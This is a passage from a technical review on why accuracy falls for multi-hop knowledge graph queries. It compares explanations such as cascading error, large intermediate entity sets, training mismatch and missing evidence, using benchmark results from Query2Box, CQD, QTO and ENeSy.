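The experiments in the same paper show that a second link does not always lower accuracy. They measured accuracy with Kendall's τ, which compares the predicted order of entities with the true order and is 100 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. From one-link (1p) to two-link (2p) queries, the basic method's τ fell from 72.0 to 54.9 on a graph of jobs and skills and from 15.0 to 2.4 on a graph of everyday concepts, but it rose from 66.6 to 70.9 on a graph of protein interactions.

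On the everyday concepts, much of the drop occurred because the link predictor's confidences were biased towards zero, so too many fell below the required minimums. Lowering the minimums to compensate raised τ from 2.4 to 11.8 on 2p, but only from 15.0 to 16.6 on 1p. No query was deeper than two links, so the experiments don't show how the error grows on longer chains.

### Growing intermediate sets

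Ren and colleagues counted the answers to their Query2Box test queries, including the answers that need no prediction. The averages were:

| Type | FB15k-237 | NELL995 |
|---|---|---|
| 1p | 13.3 | 8.5 |
| 2p | 131.4 | 56.6 |
| 3p | 215.3 | 65.3 |
| 2i | 69.0 | 30.3 |
| 3i | 48.9 | 15.9 |
| 2i1p | 593.8 | 310.0 |
| 1p2i | 257.7 | 144.9 |

The 593.8 may be a copying error, since the paper gives exactly the same number for FB15k.

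Query types with more answers tend to have lower scores. Across the nine types in the test, including the two with "or", the rank correlation between the average number of answers and Query2Box's MRR is −0.80 on FB15k-237 and −0.87 on NELL995.

However, a large answer set can't directly push an answer down the list, because the test ranks each answer only against entities that are not answers. Ren and Leskovec's newer test set also leaves out queries with more than 100 answers, yet Query2Box's 3p score is much lower there than on the original set. If large answer sets were the obstacle, leaving out those queries should have raised the score.

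The number of intermediate entities is a more likely cause, because each one can add wrong candidates that rank above the right answer. Suppose that, for each person, the link predictor ranks one wrong company above that person's unrecorded employer. On a 1p query about one person, the right company comes second, for a reciprocal rank of 0.5. A 2p query might reach 13 prize winners through known links, with only one winner's employer unrecorded. If each winner adds a different wrong company above the right one, the right company comes 14th, for a reciprocal rank of 0.07, even though the query still has only one missing link and the predictor is as good as before.

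This would explain why adding a known link lowers accuracy so much. Taken literally, it also implies that accuracy should be much lower on 3p than on 2p, since the last step of a 3p query may start from more than a hundred entities. On the standard FB15k-237 queries, however, QTO's score on answers with one missing link falls by less than a point from 2p to 3p. The wrong candidates probably overlap. The same few large companies may rank near the top for all of a hundred people, so the number of wrong candidates stops growing.

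Gregucci and colleagues looked for the effect in CQD's results. They grouped answers by the number of known entities that matched the query's intermediate variables, from none to 100 or more. CQD's MRR fell as this number rose, on both the old and the new benchmarks. They argue that some of these entities help by supplying part of the route to the answer, while others mislead the model.

This is a correlation for a single model. CQD's beam search is more likely to drop a needed entity when there are many to choose from, and predictions from relations that lead to many entities may be less accurate for other reasons. Repeating the analysis with QTO, which keeps every entity, would remove the effect of the beam. A stronger experiment would add known but irrelevant intermediate entities to a fixed set of queries and measure how far the correct answers fall in the ranking.

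### Training without missing links

Ren and colleagues found the answers to their training queries by matching each query against the training graph, so that graph contains every link behind a training answer. The same is true of Guu and colleagues' training paths.

Training can also penalize correct answers. For each training query, Query2Box uses random entities that are not answers on the training graph as wrong examples. Some may be correct answers that depend on a missing link, and training then pushes them away from the query. This should happen more often for deep queries, because they have more answers.

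Zhu and colleagues hid links while training GNN-QE, which makes training more like the test. But GNN-QE still scores only 4.4 on 2p queries in FB15k237+H when both links are missing, close to QTO's 3.8.

QTO and CQD are the clearest evidence against this explanation. They train only on single links, so they have no complex training queries that could differ from the test queries, yet their scores fall just as far. Single-link training also uses only known links, which creates its own mismatch, but that mismatch already affects the 1p score.

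Training on complex queries can help even when none of their links is missing, as it seems to have done for BetaE on 3p. To measure the effect of the mismatch, one could remove some links from the training graph and build training queries whose answers depend on one, two or three of them. If the mismatch matters, a model trained on these queries should score higher on chains with several missing links than one trained on the same number of ordinary queries.

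### When the evidence runs out

According to *Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction* (2024), the known facts in a graph entail some of the missing ones and make others likely. They may not do either for every missing fact. If the graph doesn't record Ben's employer and contains nothing else that bears on where he works, no method can do better than guess.

Even an ideal reasoner would then lose accuracy with depth. Suppose the evidence narrows each missing link down to five equally likely entities, only one of which is right. The reasoner can do no better than list the five in random order, so the expected reciprocal rank is

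(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5 = 0.457.

For two missing links there are 5 × 5 = 25 equally likely answers, assuming that no two routes lead to the same entity. The best possible scores are:

| Missing links | Equally likely answers | Best possible MRR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 45.7 |
| 2 | 25 | 15.3 |
| 3 | 125 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 625 | 1.1 |

This reasoner combines its steps perfectly, but its score falls faster than multiplication predicts (20.9 for two links and 9.5 for three). A steep drop alone therefore doesn't show that a model is bad at combining steps.

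Large intermediate sets also lower the best achievable accuracy. Suppose a query reaches 13 people through known links, one of them has an unrecorded employer, and nothing in the graph indicates which one. With five possible employers for each person, there are 65 equally likely answers and the best possible MRR is 7.3, although only one link is missing. Some of the accuracy lost with large intermediate sets may therefore be unavoidable.

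The actual ceiling on FB15k237+H is unknown, and these numbers can't be used to estimate it because real evidence is uneven. The seven models that Gregucci and colleagues tested on that dataset had similarly low scores on 2p answers with both links missing. Because the models' designs are so different, the similar scores might mean that they are all near the ceiling, but a shared weakness could produce the same result.

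A synthetic graph with known rules could settle the question:

1. Generate random facts, including who is a colleague of whom and where some people work.
2. Apply a rule, such as "colleagues have the same employer", to derive more facts.
3. Remove some of the derived facts from the training graph, but keep the facts that imply them.
4. Ask path queries that depend on one, two or three of the removed facts.

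A program that knows the rules can restore the whole graph, so the maximum score is 100 at every depth and any drop is due to the model. If the rules hold only 80 per cent of the time, the program can compute the best possible ranking, which gives a lower but known maximum.

Liu, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion*, built test sets of this sort for single links. They object that the usual random split doesn't account for which facts imply which others. In their benchmarks, known rules imply every missing fact, the training set includes examples of each rule being applied, and the false candidate facts are chosen to detect models that have learned rules outside the intended set.

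*Understanding Expressivity of GNN in Rule Learning* (2023) tested the effect of missing evidence by removing random links from synthetic graphs with known rule structures. For a structure called C₃, the accuracy of a graph neural network, QL-GNN, was 89.9 per cent with 5 per cent of the links removed, 83.7 per cent with 10 per cent removed and 52.3 per cent with 20 per cent removed. If a C₃ rule needs three links, as its name suggests, all three would remain 86, 73 and 51 per cent of the time at these removal rates. The last figure is very close to the measured accuracy, as expected if the network failed mainly where links were missing. But removing links may also have made the rules harder to learn.

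Neither of these studies chains several missing facts together, so they leave the ceiling for long paths open.

### ENeSy: correcting the chain at every step

The best way to test an explanation is to remove the supposed cause. Xu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Neural-Symbolic Entangled Framework for Complex Query Answering* (2022), designed a model, ENeSy, to stop errors from cascading. It keeps two versions of each intermediate set, a vector and a list that gives every entity a probability. Each projection has five steps:

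1. Apply the link predictor RotatE, which rotates the current vector by an amount that depends on the relation.
2. Look up where the known links lead from the current list of entities.
3. Convert the rotated vector into probabilities, which are higher for entities closer to it.
4. Add these probabilities to those from the look-up, and rescale the total to 1.
5. Average the entities' vectors, weighted by the combined probabilities and a small neural network, and start the next projection from the result.

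The last step pulls the vector back towards real entities. This addresses the leftover distance that Guu and colleagues blamed for cascading error.

Xu and colleagues compared plain RotatE, which applies one rotation after another, with the vector half of ENeSy. Both trained only on single links. QTO's scores with RotatE, from Bai and colleagues' separate experiment, make a useful third row. All the scores are for the standard FB15k-237 queries:

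| Method | 1p | 2p | 3p | 3p as share of 1p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE alone | 42.8 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 8% |
| ENeSy, vector half | 41.9 | 10.1 | 7.1 | 17% |
| QTO with RotatE | 43.8 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 22% |

ENeSy's correction raises the 2p score by 46 per cent and more than doubles the 3p score, while the 1p score falls slightly. Xu and colleagues take the growing relative gain as evidence that cascading error was the main limitation. But the absolute gains are similar, 3.2 points for 2p and 3.8 for 3p, and most of the drop from 1p to 2p remains.

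Some of the gain also comes from the look-up in step 2, because most answers in this test have only one missing link and ENeSy can find the other links in the graph. Running ENeSy without that step would show how much the correction contributes by itself.

The complete ENeSy model, which combines the vector and the list to rank answers, scored 11.7 on 2p and 8.6 on 3p after further training on complex queries. FuzzQE, which has no such correction, scored 13.3 and 10.2. Xu and colleagues suggest that ENeSy would match FuzzQE on paths if it used FuzzQE's projection operator instead of RotatE, but they give no results for that combination.

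### What each explanation accounts for

Cascading error matters most for models that feed one approximate result into the next step. It explains much of the difference between the first and last rows of the ENeSy table, and most of CQD's poor results on chains of known links. It can't explain QTO's drop from 46.7 on 1p to 14.4 on 2p answers with one missing link, because QTO searches exactly and looks up the known link without error.

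Growing intermediate sets are the best explanation for that drop, which is also the main drop on the standard benchmarks, where nearly every answer has a single missing link. This explanation is supported only by a plausible mechanism and a correlation found with CQD, so it needs to be tested in a controlled experiment.

The mismatch between training and test can further lower the accuracy of models that train on complex queries, such as Query2Box and GNN-QE. It is at most a secondary cause, because methods that avoid such training do no better when every link is missing.

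A lack of evidence seems most likely to matter in the further fall from 14.4 to 3.8, when the second link is missing as well. A missing first link also makes the intermediate set uncertain, so weak predictions and large sets compound each other. How much of this fall a better model could recover depends on the ceiling, which is unknown.
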